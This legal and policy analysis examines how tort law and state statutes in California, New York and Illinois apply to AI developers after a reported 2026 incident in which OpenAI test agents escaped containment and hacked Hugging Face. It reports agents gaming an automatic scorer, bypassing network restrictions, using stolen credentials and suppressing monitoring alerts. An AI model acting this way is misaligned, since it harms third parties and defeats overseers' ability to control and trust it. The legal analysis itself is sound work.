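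No court has ruled on any of these allegations. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, which covers Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, mentions no further filing. Even a case that ends early could be informative. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring, and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. However, a settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

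### Public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a way to punish people who blocked highways or fouled rivers. California's Civil Code now defines a nuisance as anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Judges also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, which they decide by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

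Bonta weighs the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. Few people would defend unsafe testing, but OpenAI would probably describe the same conduct as safety work, because a company has to test a model with its safeguards off to learn what an attacker who removed them could do. The state could accept this and still argue that the containment was poor.

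States have had mixed results using nuisance law against manufacturers. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company had no control over the drugs once it had sold them. OpenAI cannot make that argument about a prototype it kept. It still controls the testing, so a judge could order it to fix or stop the activity that caused the problem. OpenAI's decision not to release the model therefore helps a nuisance claim, even though it is the biggest obstacle to a product-liability claim.

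OpenAI has a better argument about the number of people affected. The July attack seriously harmed one company and did less damage to a handful of others, and several separate private injuries don't necessarily amount to interference with a right everyone shares. Bonta responds mostly by warning of future attacks on power grids, hospitals, emergency services and banks, and he alleges that any service that depends on an internet connection could be at risk.

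Courts sometimes act on a danger before it causes injury. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a hazardous-waste landfill and making its owner dig up the waste, because experts had testified that the chemicals would probably escape. To get a similar order, Bonta would need comparable evidence that more escapes are likely. He has some. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. But the more he relies on risks to power grids and hospitals, the more his case resembles a matter for national-security officials.

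### Unfair business practices

The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the business did not intend to deceive anyone.

The deception theory is probably the state's simplest. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. To win on that claim, he needs to show what OpenAI said and how it tested its models, but not that software is a product or that an agent's conduct counts as its developer's.

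OpenAI might reply that it was describing its research practices, not advertising. Nike tried a similar defense after critics accused it of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that the company's public replies were commercial speech, so a plaintiff could challenge them as misleading under this law.

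Private groups can use the same statute, but with more difficulty, because since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is challenging. That should help the four nonprofits that sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November, four days before Bonta sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. It also cites incidents involving companies other than OpenAI, including a false tip that an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder.

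A judge in either case could also refuse the injunction. California courts sometimes decline to act under this statute when a plaintiff asks them to do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court would not decide whether nursing homes had enough staff, because it would have had to determine how many hours of care each home had to provide. An order to monitor AI agents adequately would raise a similar difficulty, because the judge would have to decide how many agents one monitor can watch and which alarms must stop a test.

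### Negligence

Hugging Face would more naturally sue for negligence. It would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. To use invented numbers, suppose that a test has a 5% chance of letting agents out, that an escape would cost other people $50 million, and that better isolation would halve the chance. The isolation is worth 2.5% of $50 million, or $1.25 million, so a company that could have bought it for $1 million and didn't was careless. The alarm of 27 June matters under this formula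 because it gave OpenAI reason to think an escape much more likely, and pausing the run would have been a small burden.

Pusateri's point that every major laboratory has the same problem is a weaker defense than it sounds. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts. Most tugs lacked them, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices. If every laboratory knew that agents misbehave in testing, an escape would also have been easier to foresee.

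A defendant can be negligent even if nobody directed the agents. A landowner who carelessly lets a bonfire spread is responsible for the damage to a neighbor's barn, even if nobody meant the fire to reach it. Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

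Hugging Face would have difficulty recovering damages because its losses were mostly financial. Courts readily award damages for physical injury and property damage, but they are wary of awarding them for financial loss that comes without either. After a gas well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, leaked for months in 2015 and 2016, nearby businesses sued for lost income. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the gas company owed them no duty in negligence to prevent purely financial losses. Hugging Face could argue that compromised machines are damaged property, or that OpenAI had a special relationship with it, but neither argument is certain to succeed. A state that sues for an injunction and civil penalties avoids this problem.

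In RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that tort law already exposes careless developers to significant legal risk, during testing and storage as well as after release. They expected developers who fall short of the industry's best safety practices to face the most exposure, with large differences between states. They also thought the standard could rise without legislation. If researchers and industry bodies publish better safety procedures, a plaintiff can cite them as precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. Negligence law can therefore adapt more easily than a statute that fixes today's precautions, but developers find out whether they met the standard only after someone sues.

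### Abnormally dangerous activities

Anyone who carries on certain hazardous activities must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), the California Supreme Court applied this strict liability to a pest controller whose cyanide gas had spread from a basement into a neighbouring drugstore and poisoned an employee. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that many judges follow, lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify: the degree of risk, how great the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

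Running hacking agents with reduced safeguards is uncommon and plainly risky, but it is also valuable. The dispute would centre on whether reasonable care could have eliminated the risk. The two California complaints differ on this, although neither rests on this doctrine. The nonprofits allege that there is "no reliable method" to control these systems, which is close to what a strict-liability plaintiff must prove. Bonta alleges a preventable failure of safeguards and monitoring. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a chemical leak from a rail car because, as far as the record showed, ordinary care would have prevented it. By the same reasoning, stronger evidence from Bonta that OpenAI could have contained the agents would weaken the case for strict liability.

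This could change as models improve. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI research published in November that found more capable models are harder to supervise. If that trend continues, some future escape may happen despite every reasonable precaution, and strict liability would fit better than negligence. But strict liability would still mainly cover physical harm to people and property, so it would do little for a company that lost only data.

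### Whether an unreleased model is a product

Strict liability for defective products comes closest to the idea of loss of control as a product-safety harm. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court made manufacturers liable for defects in products they place on the market, without proof of carelessness. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

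Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test, but that would not defeat a claim in California. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a defective Rambler struck another car, and the court let the people in that car proceed with their suit against the Rambler's manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders deserve even more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect what they buy.

Whether software counts as a product is less settled. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court applying New Jersey law held that an algorithm used in bail decisions was not a product, because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway let her product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's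 design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Conway's distinction would favour a plaintiff suing over an escaped AI system, since breaking into a server does not express an idea.

Because of this uncertainty, lawyers plead several theories at once. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges both strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design, so part of the case can survive a ruling that a chatbot is not a product. People who never used the chatbot are also suing. The plaintiff in Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) says a ChatGPT user threatened her.

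OpenAI's strongest defense to a product claim over the July attack would be that it never put the prototype on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part, was on sale, but a plaintiff would be suing over a test version that no customer could buy. Bonta seems to have anticipated this defense. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses the company of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", but neither of his claims requires him to prove that the prototype was a product. His car comparison best fits a company that drives an unsafe prototype on public roads, which would usually face claims of negligence and nuisance.

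Florida did not have this problem because it sued over ChatGPT, which anyone can use. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier's office says ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence while OpenAI assures users that it is safe. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot by the time California sued over the company's agents.

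Florida has a released product and injured users, but it must show that the chatbot's words caused what the users then did, and OpenAI can argue that those words are protected speech. California has little trouble with causation, because the agents did the damage themselves and OpenAI has admitted the agents were its own. But its case involves no product on the market and few victims. A serious escape by a commercially available agent would give a plaintiff the advantages of both cases.

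### Harms too large to compensate

These doctrines work best when the defendant can pay damages and the victims survive to sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules set in advance. Lawsuits do better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and they cost less to administer because courts act only when something goes wrong. Rules do better when companies could cause more harm than they can pay for, or are likely to escape suit. AI developers know more about their models than any regulator, which favors lawsuits, but both reasons for preferring rules also apply to a catastrophe.

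Plaintiffs cannot collect more than a defendant and its insurers have. A company with $100 billion has the same financial reason to avoid a $10 trillion accident as a $100 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. Insurance can help with ordinary accidents, but the nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that the entire insurance industry may not be able to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Money cannot bring back the dead, and an irreversible loss of control might leave no functioning court to award damages.

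A victim might also be unable to prove causation. In July Hugging Face could not identify the agents' owner from its own logs, and if several companies' agents were loose at once, a victim might not be able to show which had done the damage. California courts can sometimes shift the burden of proof to the defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, and the court made each prove that his shot had not injured the man's eye. That rule helps much less when the victim cannot name the possible defendants, as with an unknown number of developers or a model that anyone can download.

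In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in cases where the harm is smaller and people survive, because a developer will never pay in full for the worst outcomes. The award would reflect the catastrophe that the developer's conduct risked as well as the injury it caused.

Suppose a company can pay at most $100 billion. Each year it runs a 10% risk of a contained escape costing $50 million and a 1-in-10,000 risk of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion.

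| Event | Expected harm per year | Expected ordinary damages per year |
|---|---|---|
| Contained escape | $5 million | $5 million |
| Catastrophe | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Both | $1.005 billion | $15 million |

The company avoids liability for $990 million of expected harm a year. Contained escapes happen on average once in ten years, so to close that gap a court would have to add punitive damages of $9.9 billion to the $50 million award each time. If only half of the escapes led to a judgment, the punitive award would have to double. Suppose a safety programme costing $200 million a year would halve both risks. It would prevent about $500 million of expected harm a year, but under ordinary damages it would save the company only $7.5 million, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it. With the punitive award, the company's saving would match the harm prevented.

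The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are a serious problem because experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe by far more than a factor of ten. If it were 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $99 billion, almost everything the company has. A defender of the proposal can reply that regulators face the same uncertainty, and that awarding only ordinary damages in effect treats most of the risk as zero. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation because the numbers are uncertain, but a regulator can revise a mistaken rule more easily than a company can recover from a mistaken $99 billion verdict.

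Constitutional due process is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. The ratio in this example is 198 to 1. A nine-to-one cap would allow $450 million per escape, which would recover less than 5% of the missing $990 million a year. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. But those potential losses were a few million dollars in a dispute over oil and gas rights, whereas Weil's punitive damages would be based on the deaths of strangers in a disaster that did not happen.

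Weil's remedy also depends on small accidents being a good guide to large ones. A company could spend its safety budget preventing the embarrassing escapes that lead to lawsuits while doing little about rarer and worse failures. A developer facing billions in damages might also hide that its agents had attacked a stranger, and the law would then need strong reporting duties to work.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law is useful but cannot replace regulation, partly because developers could cause more harm than they could pay for. Weil has argued that liability should be central because it makes the companies that understand the systems best responsible for finding precautions. On catastrophes, van der Merwe and his colleagues have the better case, unless a legislature adopts Weil's punitive damages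 rule and the rule survives a legal challenge. To adopt it, California would have to change its law, which allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, would reduce the role of tort law. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who submit to government-supervised private standards bodies should get protection from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection would not have covered OpenAI in July, because no customer had misused anything.

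## State safety statutes that name loss of control

California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes that name loss of control and set rules AI developers must follow before anything goes wrong. California enacted the first in 2025, and the other two copy most of it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a common state-level model. Only California's statute was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

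### The vetoed SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at such a law was SB 1047, a 2024 bill to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems".

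The bill would have required developers to hire independent auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings.

Newsom then convened experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Wiener put those recommendations into his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version.

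### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses two definitions, one for the risks that developers must manage and one for the events they must report. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

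- giving expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Any later fine-tuning counts toward the frontier-model threshold of 10^26 training operations. Property includes intangible property such as data, but a fall in a company's share value does not count. Legislators excluded lawful federal government activity and harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere.

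This definition covers a model that its developer stores or uses but never releases, so a regulator does not have to show that the model is a product.

A critical safety incident is any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
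4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The statute does not define loss of control. "Evading" suggests that the model acts to escape, which would leave out cases where people hand over too much authority.

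The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the same two definitions. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

### Frameworks, reports and audits

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

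The company chooses the content of its framework, but the state can penalise it for not following the framework. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

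Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, though they too must report critical safety incidents. The main penalty clauses apply only to large ones.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
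| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts to support a reasonable belief |
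| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who sues for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The New York signing dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The start date for Illinois incident reporting comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 three days before the first hostile action that Hugging Face could reconstruct.

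New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, and can charge $1,000 for each day it is missing. Neither state lets injured people sue under its statute, but all three statutes leave existing rights to sue untouched, including for negligence.

Critics of SB 53 have focused on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. The group, which lobbies for AI regulation, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

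Illinois legislators addressed part of this problem by requiring an audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, have access to unredacted documents, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and made the required disclosures, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

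### Would the Hugging Face break-in have been reportable?

Even if the models behind the July attack were above the computing threshold, as is likely for OpenAI's most capable systems, California law did not require a report just because the attack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense.

Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. Those involving model weights and loss of control require a death or physical injury, and nobody reported either. The catastrophic-risk kind requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, and nobody has published a loss close to $1 billion.

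Any duty to report would therefore have to come from the entry on deception, which requires no injury. OpenAI's best argument would be that the agents deceived Hugging Face by using stolen credentials, whereas the statute requires deception against the developer. The agents also tried to fool OpenAI's automatic scorer, but a scorer measures performance and is arguably neither a control nor a monitor. The state could reply that the agents subverted OpenAI's network restrictions, which plainly were controls, but it would still have to show that they did so by deception and not just by exploiting faulty software.

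The exception for testing would give OpenAI only limited help, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. As KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". If the exception covered everything that happened during any test, a developer could lose control of a model in a badly contained experiment and never have to report the model's deception.

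The state would also have to prove that the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" would help the state's case. But the statute sets no baseline for measuring the increase, and OpenAI could argue that the behavior of agents pursuing a test score showed little about whether a model would cause 50 deaths.

State officials quickly decided that the attack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, when much less was known about what the agents had done to avoid its controls. The Institute for Law & AI considered all three statutes and found the answer "far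 from clear". Snow was probably right on the evidence he had. The later reports make the deception entry arguable, but a penalty case based on it would be hard to win.

The New York and Illinois statutes were not yet in force. If they had been, the answer would have depended on the same four entries, but the deadlines would have been shorter. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so if the incident was reportable, the report would have been due by 4 August in California and by 23 July in the other two states. An attorney general in New York or Illinois might argue for an earlier date, because the 72 hours can start once a company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and in May OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

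To be covered by New York's *S. 8828*, a model must also be "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". An unreleased prototype running on servers outside the state might not be covered, unless a model that breaks into a computer in New York counts as "operating" there.

Earlier drafts of these laws would have fit the attack better. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model autonomously did something a user had not requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 had nearly the same provision. Both would still have required proof of increased risk, which is difficult, but neither required deception. In March 2026, four months before the attack, New York's amendments replaced the act's list of reportable incidents with California's.

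An incident in a training run might test the current definitions better. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California alleges an agent escaped its closed environment during such a run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. No evaluation was under way, so the exception would not apply. The agents that suppressed OpenAI's monitoring alerts are an even stronger case, because hiding activity from a monitor is close to the statute's example of deception. The state would still have to prove that either event materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

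Other parts of SB 53 could apply to what happened in July even if the reporting duty did not. OpenAI had to follow its own framework and send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not an incident has occurred. These whistleblower rules use a wider definition of critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that damages property, but loss of control still counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

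The public would have learned little even from a report, because California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, beginning in 2027. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents when Bonta sued, but had admitted more than 80 to investigators.

The gap led OpenAI to ask California in August to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Wiener told Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that leaving such an attack outside the law was a mistake. In September he joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who had sponsored their states' versions, in asking the laboratories to negotiate an independently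 verified agreement on the pace of development. They said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but that a voluntary pact should not replace legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

A narrow amendment could close most of the gap by adding serious property damage, or unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, to the loss-of-control entry. Regulators would then receive more reports of minor escapes, but reporting burdens a developer far less than an audit or a delayed release would.

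### One list for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Different officials would normally handle the three kinds of catastrophe in these statutes. Helping someone build a nuclear weapon is close to the core of national security even on the narrow definition. A cyberattack could fall to the military, the FBI or a local prosecutor, depending on who was behind it. A model that evades its developer's control may involve no hostile person. Legislators grouped the three because a developer can create all of these risks by training one model and would use many of the same precautions against them.

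California's findings, the statements of purpose at the start of a bill, describe risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". New York's findings repeat the beginning of California's sentence but leave out the examples.

Both states describe their interest as public safety. According to the findings, prompt incident reports tell authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and openness about AI can help protect consumers. California placed SB 53 in its Business and Professions Code, which also contains the Unfair Competition Law, and New York placed the RAISE Act in its General Business Law.

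SB 53 refers to national security only in provisions that limit what developers must publish or what officials may share. A developer can redact information to protect U.S. national security, and officials must weigh that interest before sharing a report. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Regulators in all three states can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard at least as strict as their own.

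SB 315 has no legislative findings, so evidence of its purpose has to come from elsewhere. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of "transparency, accountability and public safety" in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Didech had introduced a related House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". He argued that Illinois had to act because Washington had not. That is a weaker basis for state legislation than a claim that the subject belongs to the states, and it would lose its force if Congress passed its own law.

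Courts deciding whether federal law preempts a state law look at the state law's effects as well as its stated purpose. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), Illinois argued that its licensing rules for hazardous-waste workers protected the public as well as the workers. The Supreme Court still held that federal workplace-safety law preempted the rules, because their direct effect was to regulate workers' safety. A judge reviewing SB 53 would likewise look at what it requires developers to do. Most of that is publishing, reporting and following their own plans, which resembles ordinary business regulation more than defense or diplomacy.

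The size of the harms does not make the statutes unusual either. In 2018 the Camp Fire, started by a Pacific Gas and Electric power line, killed 85 people in California and destroyed billions of dollars' worth of property. Both figures exceed SB 53's thresholds. State investigators traced the cause, and a county prosecutor obtained the company's guilty plea to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

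The weapons entry is harder to defend as a purely local matter, and a company challenging SB 53 would probably begin there. The California and New York laws include severability clauses, under which a court that strikes down one part should keep whatever remains valid. A judge could in principle remove weapons from the list and keep loss of control. That might be awkward in practice, because a developer writes one framework for all three risks, and some measures that keep thieves from copying a model's weights also keep the model from copying them out itself.

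## The argument that only the federal government should act

Many opponents of state AI safety laws agree that frontier models could be dangerous but argue that state legislatures are the wrong bodies to deal with the danger. They make five main claims: the stakes are national, only the federal government has the necessary information and staff, one state's rules end up binding every other state, safety measures weaken the United States in its competition with China, and security requires prevention, which states are bad at. Few advocates rely on all five, and some people who accept several still want states to legislate.

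### National stakes

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, makes the broadest claim, that AI's threats to security and economic stability place the regulation of frontier models "squarely and exclusively" in federal hands. He argues from the failure of the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. Under the Articles, states charged fees on each other's trade and sometimes refused to recognise each other's court judgments, while Congress lacked the means to deal with emergencies. The framers of the Constitution responded by giving national problems to a national government. Frazier adds that Congress's failure to act on such a problem does not entitle the states to act instead.

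In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, listed five problems that might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide variety of mental tasks (*Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). They are a decisive new weapon, a shift in the military balance, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act independently in world affairs, and instability as countries race each other. The fourth problem is loss of control. Mitre described a system that could "break out of the box", operate across cyberspace and resist being switched off. He wanted defense planners to prepare for this even though it could happen without an enemy causing it.

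In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about relations between governments. They expect that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or perhaps strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also want governments to keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors and to build up their own economies and militaries with AI. A state such as Illinois cannot carry out this kind of deterrence against China, and no one proposes that it should.

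These are good reasons for the federal government to act, but they do not show that states must stay out. Mitre did not discuss state law in his testimony. Dan Hendrycks, first author on *Superintelligence Strategy*, directs the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047. He has therefore supported both a national-security strategy for AI and a state safety law within a year of each other.

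Frazier's history also weakens his argument. In Article I, the framers forbade states to coin money or make treaties, but they did not forbid them to protect public health. Frazier names contagion, along with war and economic collapse, as the kind of crisis that calls for national power. But in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), Chief Justice John Marshall listed quarantine laws and "health laws of every description" among the laws states could still enact, and he recognised that such laws would affect commerce elsewhere.

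Frazier's main example of a national threat is that AI makes biological weapons easier to create while defenses lag behind. That danger comes from a hostile person misusing AI. The example is less relevant to an agent that escapes from a badly contained test, where the first question is whether a company in San Francisco took enough care.

### Information and staff

In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former national-security lawyer at the Justice Department, doubted that California could regulate AI safety. SB 1047, then before the legislature, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. Ball and Rozenshtein asked how a state with a $60 billion budget deficit and government pay scales would recruit people able to oversee such complex technology, and how legislators without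 classified intelligence could weigh safety rules against the damage to "a geopolitically crucial industry". Legislators dropped the division from the bill two months after the article appeared, and SB 53 created no specialist regulator to replace it.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes a stronger version of the same point in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He argues that AI could raise extremely serious national-security problems within ten years, and possibly within two, and that serious regulation may then be necessary. He thinks the federal government would almost certainly have to be the regulator, because it has far more expertise and resources than any state and because only it can realistically be trusted with complex, high-stakes security projects. Since building a capable agency takes years, he concludes that Congress should start now.

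Bullock uses Illinois's audits to illustrate what states lack. The Illinois statute requires auditors to be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but developers choose and pay the auditors, so he expects auditors to compete over who can cause their customers the least trouble. The statute gives no Illinois agency explicit power to write detailed rules that would prevent this. A federal agency with that power could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licences of those who break them. He sees a similar weakness in California, where Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

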